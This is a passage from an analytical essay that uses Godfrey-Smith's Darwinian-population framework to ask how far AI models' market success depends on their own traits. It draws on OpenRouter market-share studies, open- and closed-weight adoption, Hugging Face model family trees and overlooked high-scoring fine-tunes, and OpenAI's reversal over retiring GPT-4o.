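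Older versions seem to lose share because buyers replace them, rather than because apps that rely on them lose business to apps that use newer ones. Zhang and colleagues found that versions lost share inside the 277 apps they checked almost as fast as on the whole marketplace. A new frontier version typically became one of an app's ten most-used models about a week after it reached OpenRouter.

If buyers leave an old version because a rival is more capable, the difference in success between the two depends on their own traits, so S is high in Godfrey-Smith's terms. This is true even though the cause of the old version's decline is external, since the rival's release doesn't change the old version's weights.

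### Programming and trivia

Capability matters more for some uses than others. A quiz app can survive a wrong answer from its model, but a coding program fails when its model fails. Zhang and colleagues used data from April 2024 to May 2025 to estimate how sensitive share is to capability in each of twelve uses. The table gives their estimates for five of these uses, converted into multiples of share, and shows how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share of each use.

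| Use | Part of classified tokens | Effect on share of one standard deviation of capability | Time to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | × 21 | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | × 8 | 14 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | × 9 | 29 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | × 6 | No decline |
| Trivia | 0.1% | × 1.7 | 37 weeks |

The figure for trivia is so uncertain that capability may have no effect there. Across the twelve uses, versions lost share at about the rate the formula predicts. The clear exception was translation, where old models didn't lose share, partly because translators were still adopting many of them late in their first year.

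Even in programming, where buyers respond strongly to capability, not everyone buys the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025 about 90% of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less on an index where the best scored above 0.7. For many jobs, a cheaper model is good enough. People who used models for translation, for example, paid an average of just $0.17 per million input tokens.

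### How far to trust the estimate

Capable models usually cost more, so an error in the price sensitivity $\lambda$ also affects the estimate for capability. A good estimate of $\lambda$ needs price changes unrelated to quality, which DeepSeek's cheap releases didn't provide. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the cost of running models of similar size, which they estimated from the lowest price that outside companies charged to host them. This cost helps predict which versions are expensive, but not when their prices will change.

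The main estimate of $\lambda$, 0.69, therefore still comes from comparing cheap versions with expensive ones. It implies that a 1% price rise reduces a typical version's token use by only 0.7%. If so, sellers could earn more by raising their prices, so the true $\lambda$ is probably higher. Other methods give values from 0.87 to about 2. A higher $\lambda$ would probably also raise the estimate for capability, because capable models would have won their customers even though their higher prices deterred buyers more.

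Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model. They estimate from daily price differences that a host that cuts its price by 1% gains slightly more than 1% in tokens. Some of this gain may be automatic because, as Nagle and Yue point out, OpenRouter by default uses price to distribute requests among a model's hosts. Since the hosts all run the same model, the comparison also can't show how much more buyers will pay for a better one.

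Sensitivity to capability may have fallen over time. Zhang and colleagues estimate $\theta$ at 3.19 before May 2025 and 2.56 afterward, which reduces the effect of one standard deviation of capability from a factor of 24 to a factor of 13. They think the decline is real, but the standard errors are 0.68 and 0.30, so it could be due to chance.

Their likely explanation is that buyers moved to a few leading versions that were similar to each other. The standard deviation of capability among each week's five largest paid versions fell from 0.40 to 0.28. A lead of one standard deviation would have multiplied a version's share by about 3.6 before May 2025, but by only about 2.0 after. Capability may explain less of the difference in success among the leaders even if buyers care about it almost as much as before, so buyers' sensitivity to capability and the share of variance it explains need separate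 measurement.

OpenRouter also leaves out large companies that negotiate contracts directly with model developers. Such a company may have spent months checking that a model works with its software and meets its security rules. Zhang and colleagues expect these customers to move more slowly, and describe OpenRouter's buyers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Their result is best read as an estimate of how much traits matter when little else affects buyers' choices, and it would be a mistake to apply the factor of 15 to office workers or phone owners.

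### Loyalty without much friction

Some buyers on OpenRouter nevertheless seem loyal. Fradkin looked at what happened to the use of other models after three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became popular without a visible drop in the use of any model Fradkin compared it with. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its first version was free and had a limit on use.

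This seems to conflict with the finding that rivals take most of an old version's share. The results differ partly because Fradkin counted tokens over a few weeks, while Zhang and colleagues measured shares of a fast-growing market over a year. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet does seem to have lost its customers mainly to its successor. It had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the new version's release.

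Claude's users may have moved to the next Claude out of loyalty to Anthropic, or because it was the best model for writing code. Fradkin notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without extended reasoning, it also scored lower on a coding benchmark, at 60.4% against 72.9%. It was still more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the coding apps Cline and Roo Code. Fradkin suggests possible reasons, including quality that the benchmark missed, Anthropic's reputation and coding tools that worked better with Claude.

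Multihoming, or using a mix of models, was common in those two apps and in two chat apps that Fradkin examined. But thousands of people can use the same app, and each of them might stick to one model.

Demirer and colleagues have better evidence on this point, from companies that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. A single model still accounted for over 90% of use at most of these companies, so they were probably experimenting with other models more than dividing work among them. Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models at the time, so these figures are weak evidence of whether companies mix models from different developers.

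Some early customers stay much longer than others. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that certain groups of early users kept using a model far longer than people who arrived later. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, because they think these users had found a model that fitted their needs. (The researchers work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in it.)

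Switching costs alone should keep later users as well as early ones, so the difference between the groups is some evidence that the model suits early users well. But early users may also have had more time to build software around the model, or may have been heavier users from the start. A model can keep a small loyal group even while its overall share falls rapidly.

### Paying six times as much

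The low use of open-weight models is the finding hardest to reconcile with a market that rewards merit. Nagle and Yue found that from May to September 2025, closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of its revenue. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. Yet on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the open models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. MIT Sloan quotes Nagle as saying that most organisations don't need to pay so much more for such a small improvement. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

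Estimates of open models' share vary, even for the same marketplace. Nagle and Yue's weekly figures range from 15% to 30%. Demirer and colleagues write in one place that the share stayed below 30% and in another that it reached 45% in August. But they confirm the price gap, finding that open models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score.

Nagle and Yue also compared individual models and found that open ones were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones with similar prices and scores. In Zhang and colleagues' main estimate, the effect of open weights is slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' equation also includes developer terms. Many developers sell only open models or only closed ones, so these terms capture most of the difference between open and closed models. If that explains the results,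 buyers were avoiding particular developers, or some weakness their models shared, rather than open weights themselves.

Inertia is one possible explanation for the preference for closed models. Changing a line of code is easy, but a careful buyer also has to test the new model and perhaps rewrite the instructions that worked with the old one. Taboga interprets Nagle and Yue's result partly as a sign of this extra work. But the same buyers abandoned old versions of closed models within months, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the response to a change in the alternatives occurs within five and a half weeks. To explain the preference, inertia would have to keep buyers on closed models while letting them change versions freely, which could happen if successive versions from one developer need little retesting.

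Trust could also matter, since many of the best open models came from Chinese developers and some buyers may worry about security or censorship. A buyer can avoid sending data to the model's developer by using an American company that hosts the same weights, but the host can't remove censorship that is in the weights. Nagle and Yue list an aversion to foreign models among the possible causes, along with switching costs and brand, but their data can't separate these causes.

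Or buyers may value the last 10% of performance highly. If a closed model answers 80% of questions correctly and an open one 72%, the open model scores 90% as high but makes 40% more mistakes. When a programmer has to find and fix each mistake, the extra work can easily cost more than the open model's lower price saves.

This can't explain every case, because some open models were both cheaper and better on the tests. Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B scored 75% to GPT-4.1's 67% on GPQA and 52% to its 46% on a coding test, at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 had far more users. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving buyers from closed models to cheaper, higher-scoring open ones would have cut average prices by about 70%, which they extrapolate to a saving of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

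That figure is based on the assumption that benchmark scores fully measure quality. The coding test, LiveCodeBench, uses problems from programming competitions, whereas much of the work on OpenRouter involves changing large existing programs. A model could be better at that work without scoring higher on the test. Some of the apparent preference for closed models may therefore be a response to traits the tests missed, which would raise S, rather than to names or habits, which would lower it.

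Zhang and colleagues' estimates allow a rough check on whether the last 10% could be enough. When their data begin, in early 2024, the best model led the best open-weight one by 0.76 standard deviations. At equal prices, a lead of that size gives a closed model $e^{2.74 \times 0.76}$, or about 8 times the open model's share. If the open model costs a sixth as much, that ratio shrinks by a factor of $6^{0.69}$, or about 3.4, so the closed model still has more than twice the open model's share, even with no advantage from brand or inertia.

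But this depends on price sensitivity, which nobody has measured well. If $\lambda$ is 1.39, one of the alternative values, the lower price is worth a factor of 12 and the open model should win. Buyers' preference for closed models would then need an explanation other than capability.

By spring 2026, the gap had narrowed to 0.39 standard deviations. A lead of that size is worth only a factor of 2.9, so an open model at a sixth of the price should come out slightly ahead even with the lower value of $\lambda$. Open models did gain a lot of share. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. A blog post by the investor Tunguz, comparing open and closed models in mid-2026, puts the open models' share of tokens at 69.1%.

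The timing fits the view that buyers had been paying for a real difference in capability, but a slow response to lower prices could produce much the same timing. Taboga mentions one company, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Most of the shift was probably more gradual. The four American developers' closed models handled nearly forty times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, so open models gained mainly by taking most of the growth.

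## Open-weight models: popularity, quality and derivatives

OpenRouter's records show how much people use each model, but not which models other developers build on. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models, provides better evidence of that. Anyone can download a model there, fine-tune it on their own data and upload the result as a new model, usually with a tag naming the original model. These tags make Hugging Face the closest thing in AI to a population with recorded parents and offspring.

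### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the tags of 1.86 million models to build family trees. IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, 13 were quantizations, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory, and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

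To see how alike related models are, the researchers compared their metadata, meaning labels such as task, languages and licence. They turned each model's labels into a list of numbers, one for each term, with more weight on rare terms. They calculated the similarity of two models from the angle between their lists. The similarity is 1 if the terms appear in the same proportions and 0 if the models share no terms.

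Members of a family were much more alike than random pairs of models, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. If mutations were random, two siblings would differ from each other more than either differed from the parent, so fine-tunes must tend to change in the same direction. For example, they usually list fewer languages than their parents, and their model cards (the pages that describe them) are about half as long.

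These similarities are between the models' labels, not their weights. Siblings' labels may match partly because they name the same parent, or because the same software filled them in. About 30% of derivatives have model cards that mention automatic generation. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights, so it can inherit most of its parent's abilities even if its page looks different.

### How unevenly families grow

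Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings. The average fine-tune therefore has about 1,250 siblings, so some parents must have more than a thousand children. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes.

Most of these families are wide and shallow, although a few lineages are nearly 40 generations deep. Only 40,922 fine-tunes, or 21%, have a parent that is itself a recorded fine-tune. The true share may be higher, because developers don't always record a model's parent. When someone improves a model by fine-tuning it, other people seldom build on the improved version.

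Bhandari and colleagues describe a family's growth with a formula from research on scientific citations. The number of fine-tunes $t$ months after a model's release is

$$c_t = e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1$$

where $\mu$ sets how soon the growth comes, $\sigma$ sets how long it lasts, and $\Phi$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. They call $\lambda$ the model's relative fitness. In the long run the total approaches $e^{\lambda}-1$, so any model that ends up with 1,000 fine-tunes has a $\lambda$ of 6.9, whatever the reason for its success.

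Bhandari and colleagues also applied the formula to downloads. Using 20 days of data from the early burst of publicity around DeepSeek's R1, they predicted that the model would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. By May 2026, more than a year later, it had 24.8 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

### Better models that few people use

Random copying can also produce a few giant families, so the size of a family doesn't show that its founder was good. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, searched for better models that people had overlooked. They tested 2,026 models from four families, descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (3B means 3 billion weights). Models in the same family share the same basic architecture and size, so differences in running cost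 can't explain why people prefer one to another.

The researchers took the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 random ones from each family. They did the same for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. They dropped any models that wouldn't run and tested the rest on 2,500 questions each, split equally among science, common sense, general knowledge, Python programming and school mathematics.

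They call a model a hidden gem if it is outside the most downloaded 1% of its family, scores in the top 1%, and outscores every model in the most downloaded 1%. They found one in every family on every test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Family | Mathematics: popular model | Mathematics: hidden gem | All tests: average model | All tests: popular model | All tests: hidden gem |
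|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 83.5 | 89.0 | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 89.7 | 92.1 | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6 | 80.7 | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama 8B | 83.2 | 96.0 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 |

Popularity is a useful guide to a model's quality, although Kahana and colleagues are right to conclude that users don't reliably find the best models. Across all tests, the popular model beat the average one by 11 to 18 percentage points. Outside the Mistral family, the best hidden gem beat the popular model by at most 3.4 points. Someone who downloads the official Qwen 7B gives up less than a point of general performance. But people may choose the official version for its maker's name and get a good model as a result, so this doesn't prove that they recognise quality.

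Poor documentation may be one reason people miss the gems. There were 24 gems, one for each family on each of the five tests and overall. Nineteen had no performance results on their pages, and three had only irrelevant ones, such as scores in South-East Asian languages. So for 22 of the 24 (92%), the page had no information about what the model did well.

The Llama model that scored 96.0% in mathematics is one of the two exceptions. Nvidia made it, and the model's page reports results on the same mathematics test, so neither an unknown maker nor missing documentation explains why so few people use it. A more likely explanation is that most people who download a Llama model want a general assistant or a starting point for their own fine-tune, and a mathematics specialist could be worse at both.

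### How much of the gain is luck?

Choosing the highest of hundreds of scores exaggerates how good the winner is, because the winner has probably been lucky as well as good. Each test had about 500 questions. For a model that would get 83.2% right in the long run, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.832 \times 0.168}{500}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. If 600 models were all exactly this good and their errors were independent, the best of them would still score about 88% on average. The real exaggeration is probably smaller, since every model answered the same questions and an easy set would help them all. On the other hand, the researchers ran each model with and without its system prompt and kept the better result, which gives luck another chance.

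Luck of this size can't explain a rise from 83.2% to 96.0%, or the doubling of Mistral's mathematics score. But it could easily explain some of the smaller gains, such as Qwen 7B's improvement of 0.8 points across all tests, which is only about one standard error even with 2,500 questions.

Kahana and colleagues repeated their search 100 times to find out how few questions it needed to identify a top model, but they don't report retesting the winners on new questions. A simple check would be to choose the winners with half of the questions and score them on the other half.

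Their tests may also reward traits that matter little to users. They cut off responses in mathematics and programming after 512 tokens and other responses after 50, so a model that explains its reasoning at length could be cut off before it gives an answer. A fine-tune can also score well because its training data resembled the test. The five tests don't cover long conversations or most languages, so a model that scores lower could still be the better choice for many people.

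### Popularity and documentation

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, compared models' popularity with their performance on one task, judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. They tested the 500 most downloaded models for this task on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, sorted by difficulty into seven sets. The rank correlation between downloads and performance ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 across these sets and was 0.27 on 1,000 new Reddit comments. Even at 0.27, download rank accounts for only about 7% of the variance in performance rank.

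Popular models weren't reliably better starting points for further training either. When the researchers gave all the models the same additional training, the correlation between popularity and performance turned slightly negative on five of the seven sets.

The link between popularity and usefulness may be stronger than these figures suggest. Kadasi and colleagues cite a model that ranked 12th in downloads but 266th in performance on easy tweets, but that model is for German and the tweets were in English. The 100 most downloaded models had over 99.99% of all downloads for this task, so the other 400 had hardly any, and the order among them may be mostly accidental.

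Documentation was much more closely linked to popularity. The rank correlation between downloads and the completeness of a model's card was 0.62. Completeness had a correlation of at most 0.23 with performance, so popular models seem unlikely to have more complete cards only because they perform better.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found a similar pattern among 66,909 models of all kinds. They recorded 31 features of each model and its page, such as the length of the model card, the number of code examples and the file size, but none that measured how well the model worked. They trained a program to distinguish the most downloaded 10% of models from the least downloaded 80%, leaving out the 10% in between.

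The program achieved an AUC of 0.861, which means it gives a random popular model a higher score than a random unpopular one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the middle group made the task easier. The program did less well at labelling individual models. It found 44% of the popular ones, and 39% of those it labelled popular were not. The most useful feature was the length of the card, which had a median of 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones.

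A feature can predict popularity without causing it. A longer model card may attract users, but developers may also write more about a model once it becomes popular. Large companies may write better cards and have more famous names. Wu and colleagues say their results aren't causal and that they didn't fully control for reputation. Researchers could test the effect by writing fuller cards for a random half of a set of neglected models, much as van de Rijt and others gave early donations to random Kickstarter projects. If downloads rose, the cause would be extrinsic, because a model's card isn't part of its weights.

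### What a download counts

Software downloads some models automatically, so a download isn't always the result of a person choosing a model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) give the example of OPT-125M in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. It is a small model that the software project vLLM downloads for its own tests. To reduce this problem, they counted at most one download per user per day. In many of their comparisons, they also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's release, since old software can keep fetching a model that hardly anyone uses.

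Download counts can also understate a model's use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Lambert and Brand report that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, accounted for 27% of the tokens of leading open models on OpenRouter by January, without a matching number of downloads.

Many people also get a model from someone other than its maker. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14.2%. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit such downloads to the original model and sometimes to the repackaged one. For an evolutionary account, crediting the original makes more sense when repackaging leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

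Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes, the site's other measure of popularity.

### Which models have the most derivatives?

Nobody seems to have separated the effects of a base model's capability, size, licence and maker on how many derivatives it has, although there is some evidence on each.

Capability probably helps a model become popular. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in quality rankings in late 2024, and Chinese models later took a much larger lead in adoption than in quality. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can create a large one in adoption, because people choose the best model by default. If so, S is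 high, but C (the smoothness of the fitness landscape) is low.

But China took the lead in quality mainly because of DeepSeek's V3, while most of the new derivatives were based on Qwen models. DeepSeek's leading models have hundreds of billions of weights, so few people can afford to fine-tune them. Qwen offers models in many sizes, including some that run on an ordinary computer.

The effect of size is easier to see within a single series, where the maker is the same. Lambert and Brand list these total downloads for the Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions, as of May 2026:

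| Billions of weights | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 | 175.0 |
| 3 | 89.4 |
| 7 | 133.8 |
| 14 | 37.6 |
| 32 | 22.2 |
| 72 | 6.7 |

Larger models in a series are generally more capable, yet the one with 1.5 billion weights had 26 times as many downloads as the one with 72 billion. This is partly because automated tests tend to use small models, and low running costs probably explain much of the rest. Size is an intrinsic trait, so S can be high even when the most capable model is the least popular. The pattern could be different for derivatives.

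There is little sign that a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model, makes much difference to a model's success. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models have one. In Laufer and colleagues' data, over 60% of the licences that developers report for models in general are also permissive. The comparison is rough because the two samples come from different years.

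Restrictive terms don't seem to stop people from making derivatives. About 15% of derivatives have a different licence from their parent model, usually a less restrictive one, which sometimes appears to breach the parent's terms. Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's success partly to its permissive licence, but Laufer and colleagues class Llama's licences as commercial and among the more restrictive.

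A developer's fame may help its models get noticed. Lambert and Brand compared models' downloads with those of similarly sized models at the same age. Six months after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model in its size class. But DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below tenth place in its class in the months after its release, although DeepSeek was also famous by then. GLM-5, from the less famous Chinese company Z.ai, had more than seven times as many downloads as the tenth-place model in its class after 90 days.

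Despite Meta's fame, its models fell from 37% of the leading open models' tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 to none by August. Llama was still the base for about 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, even though Meta released few new models. Developers may have tools and habits built around Llama, or its older, smaller models may still suit their work.

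## Does weak dependence on traits make AI models a marginal Darwinian population?

Anyone who thinks that placement, habit and luck decide most of a model's success can use Godfrey-Smith's scale to argue that AI models are a poor example of evolution by natural selection:

1. In a paradigm Darwinian population, S is high, meaning that differences in reproduction depend mostly on the members' intrinsic traits.
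2. Differences in how much people use AI models are differences in reproduction.
3. How much people use a model depends only weakly on its traits.
4. So AI models are at best a marginal Darwinian population.

Step 1 is largely right. Step 2 is false for closed models, because only the developer can build on their weights. Step 3 holds only in some markets. Even if all three were true, AI models could keep improving quickly, because engineers can make many of the improvements that selection produces in nature.

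### What inherited luck can build

Godfrey-Smith's main reason for step 1 is that extrinsic advantages can't produce much evolutionary change, even when offspring inherit them. Possums tend to live near their birthplace, so a good location can pass from parent to offspring. Over generations, more of the population comes to live in the good areas, but the possums themselves don't change. If extrinsic features are most of what matters, Godfrey-Smith writes, "other than this physical wandering, not much can happen". The philosopher Kim Sterelny quotes this passage in his part of the reviews by Dennett and colleagues.

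If people used AI models only because they came with a phone, models bundled with phones would become more common, but the models in use wouldn't get better at answering questions.

The cells of the body face the same limit. A skin cell with a mutation that makes it divide faster produces more cells like itself, but the lineage dies with the body. The ancestors of these cells lived alone, and their success depended much more on their own traits. According to O'Connor, Godfrey-Smith says that populations "de-Darwinize" when the evolution of a larger unit, such as an animal, reduces S among its parts.

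Luck also destroys good new variants while they are still rare. Suppose a new variant has on average $1+s$ offspring in a large population where everyone else averages one. If $s$ is small, a standard approximation for the chance that the variant avoids dying out is

$$P \approx \frac{2s}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the number of offspring. With a 10% advantage and a variance of 1, the chance is about 20%. If luck raises the variance to 10, it falls to about 2%. Good variants still gain ground on average, as the good models did in the market of four, but most of them disappear before they can spread. Low S therefore slows the accumulation of improvements even when it doesn't change the average direction of selection.

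### Beavers and unlucky habitats

Sterelny isn't persuaded that intrinsic traits are especially important. Living behind a deep, secure dam is not an intrinsic property of a beaver, yet beavers with better dams were fitter, and selection gradually improved dam building. He distinguishes relations that happen to an animal from relations that it makes and maintains. In his view, evolution makes no progress when offspring resemble their parents only because of outside circumstances that happen to recur.

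A defender of S can answer that the beaver's disposition to build is intrinsic and that the dam is one of its effects. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar reply about a rat's food preferences, which he counts as intrinsic even though the rat's mother and early experience helped to form them. This reply works for a model that wins a default position in a fair test, but not for one whose developer paid for the position.

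David Queller, the third reviewer, discusses animals born in "sink" habitats, where a population can survive for a long time but contributes little to later generations. Such an animal may be as fit as its luckier relatives, and Queller still considers it properly Darwinian. A good open-weight model from an unknown developer is in a similar position. Queller is right that an individual in bad surroundings can still reproduce and pass on its traits. But step 1 concerns how powerfully a whole population evolves, and a population with most of its best members in sinks would adapt slowly.

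A low score on one parameter is enough to make a population less than paradigmatic. O'Connor reads Godfrey-Smith as saying this about low fidelity of heredity, a rugged fitness landscape and low S, where S is the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic traits. But a population that is less than paradigmatic isn't necessarily marginal, because S could be intermediate. Step 1 therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in step 4, unless S is very low.

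### Users are not offspring

A closed model can have a billion users and no descendants, because nobody outside the company can train its weights further and the developer may choose not to build a successor from it. A model can also have descendants before it has many users. DeepSeek released R1, which it had built from V3, less than four weeks after V3 came out, so V3's popularity can't have been why R1 was built.

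Users' payments and complaints still influence which models have successors, but the developer also compares candidates that the public never sees. These candidates share the company's name and distribution, so if the company picks the one that does best on its tests, the choice depends almost entirely on traits. S could therefore be high for reproduction even in a market where it is low for adoption.

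Models also can't reproduce without a developer's computers and staff. Burian notes that Godfrey-Smith calls genes "scaffolded" reproducers because they depend on the cell's machinery. Models seem to be an extreme case of this. Queller doubts that scaffolding matters much. Cowbirds rely on other birds to hatch and raise their young, but they evolve complex adaptations like any other bird. Dependence on a developer is therefore a weak reason to call AI models marginal, and how the developer chooses among them matters more.

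### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case of users keeping a model running. It was the default in ChatGPT for longer than any model except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

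GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on February 13. Some business customers kept it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained GPT-4o's retirement by saying only 0.1% of users still picked it on a given day. This figure probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

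Many of the protesters were attached to the model itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o and found that 27% expressed a relationship with it, such as companionship. Others had built their work around it or objected to losing the choice. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

OpenAI had changed the weights but kept the product's name and placement, so the reaction is good evidence that people were responding to something in the weights. It isn't conclusive, because some people would have objected to any sudden replacement. GPT-4o had also been the default for a long time, which gave it an extrinsic advantage because people had got used to it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects Japanese and English comments from that August, including one from a user who mourns a lost companion and another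 from a user who complains that GPT-5 contradicts itself.

The users' campaign helped GPT-4o persist but gave it no offspring. Dennett thinks Godfrey-Smith pays too little attention to the range of cases between differences in persistence and differences in replication. The distinction matters for GPT-4o because its success in August 2025 would show up in a count of running copies but not in a count of descendants.

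The campaign may also have influenced later models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new version of ChatGPT that would let people choose a personality more like the one they had enjoyed in GPT-4o. But OpenAI had also presented GPT-5's lower tendency to create unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement. It was trying to pass on some of GPT-4o's warmth while removing one of its effects, which is closer to selective breeding than to a simple contest for users.

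### Which market pays for the next model?

Step 3 treats AI models as one population with one value of S. On OpenRouter, where buyers can switch easily, a more capable version wins a much larger share, whereas the assistant on a phone can gain users who never compare it with anything. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) suggests a reason to treat such cases separately. It argues that competition for reproduction is a core feature of paradigm populations, and adds a condition drawing on the biologist Alan Templeton's idea of exchangeability, roughly how far individuals could take one another's place. A small model that runs on a phone and a large one that writes software compete only weakly and can't easily swap roles, so they may be better placed in different populations.

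The markets also differ in how much money they provide for training the next generation of models. Suppose 90 of every 100 people use the assistant that came with their phone and 10 choose carefully, but each careful buyer spends 20 times as much. The careful buyers then supply 200 of every 290 dollars, or 69%. Most of the money for training successors would therefore depend on the models' traits, even though most adoption would depend on which assistant came with the phone.

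S can also change over time. It falls as the leading models become more alike, because traits then explain less of the difference in their success. It could rise again if users could move saved memories between assistants more easily, or if phone makers tested every candidate before choosing a default. The evidence supports step 3 only for some groups of users at some times, which isn't enough for a conclusion about AI models in general.

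### Ants, acacias and companies

A new version of Gemini inherits the Gemini name and its place on Android phones, along with whatever it gets from earlier weights. The name and the placement belong to the product line or to the company, so perhaps selection acts on the product line or the company instead of the model. Sterelny similarly argues that the structure of a termite mound could be an intrinsic property of the mound, though it isn't an intrinsic property of any termite.

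Some factors that are extrinsic to a model are intrinsic to its developer, such as the training data the developer owns and the skills of its staff. A brand is harder to classify because it exists largely in customers' minds, and a contract with a phone maker depends on the phone maker. S is therefore probably higher for companies than for models, though still well below its maximum.

But companies grow much more than they reproduce. Godfrey-Smith considers it a mistake to treat things that don't reproduce as units of selection. Boudry and Friederich list empires and human societies among the marginal cases because some grow faster than others without clearly reproducing. A company can have something like offspring when its staff leave to start another, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. The founders took their knowledge with them but didn't inherit OpenAI's customers.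 There are also only a few leading developers, so luck would have a large effect on which survive.

Product lines have the same difficulty. OpenAI has replaced many of the model versions behind ChatGPT, much as a body replaces most of its cells, but this has not produced a second ChatGPT.

A better way to describe an assistant comes from Godfrey-Smith's reply to another of Sterelny's examples, the bullhorn acacia. The tree grows hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. The two reproduce separately, even though together they look like a single well-adapted unit. A new ant colony can replace the old one in the same tree. Godfrey-Smith explains the combination through two separate lineages, each part of the other's environment.

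An assistant combines a product and a model in much the same way. Microsoft could add Anthropic's models to Copilot without changing the product's name, just as an acacia can acquire a different ant colony. On this view, a product can succeed without its model succeeding, and nobody has to decide which is the "real" unit of selection. Brand and distribution explain why products survive, but they affect the evolution of models only through the choice of models for those products.

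### Copying from rivals

Developers also borrow ideas from one another, so a successful trait can spread without any change in market share. Suppose half of all models use a good training method that has no effect on adoption, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero. If half of the developers without the method adopt it for their next model, the method's share still rises from 50% to 75% in a generation, as large a rise as selection produced in the market of four models. The whole change comes from the equation's other term, which measures the difference between parents and offspring.

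Copying therefore lets models improve even if S is low. It can also preserve an invention after the model that introduced it has failed, whereas a useful mutation usually disappears if the animal that carries it dies young.

But developers may misjudge why a rival succeeded. If an assistant gains millions of users because of a news story and other companies imitate its tone, they will spread a trait that didn't help it succeed. They can avoid this mistake by testing a borrowed idea on their own models first, and the results of those tests depend on traits even when the rival's popularity didn't.

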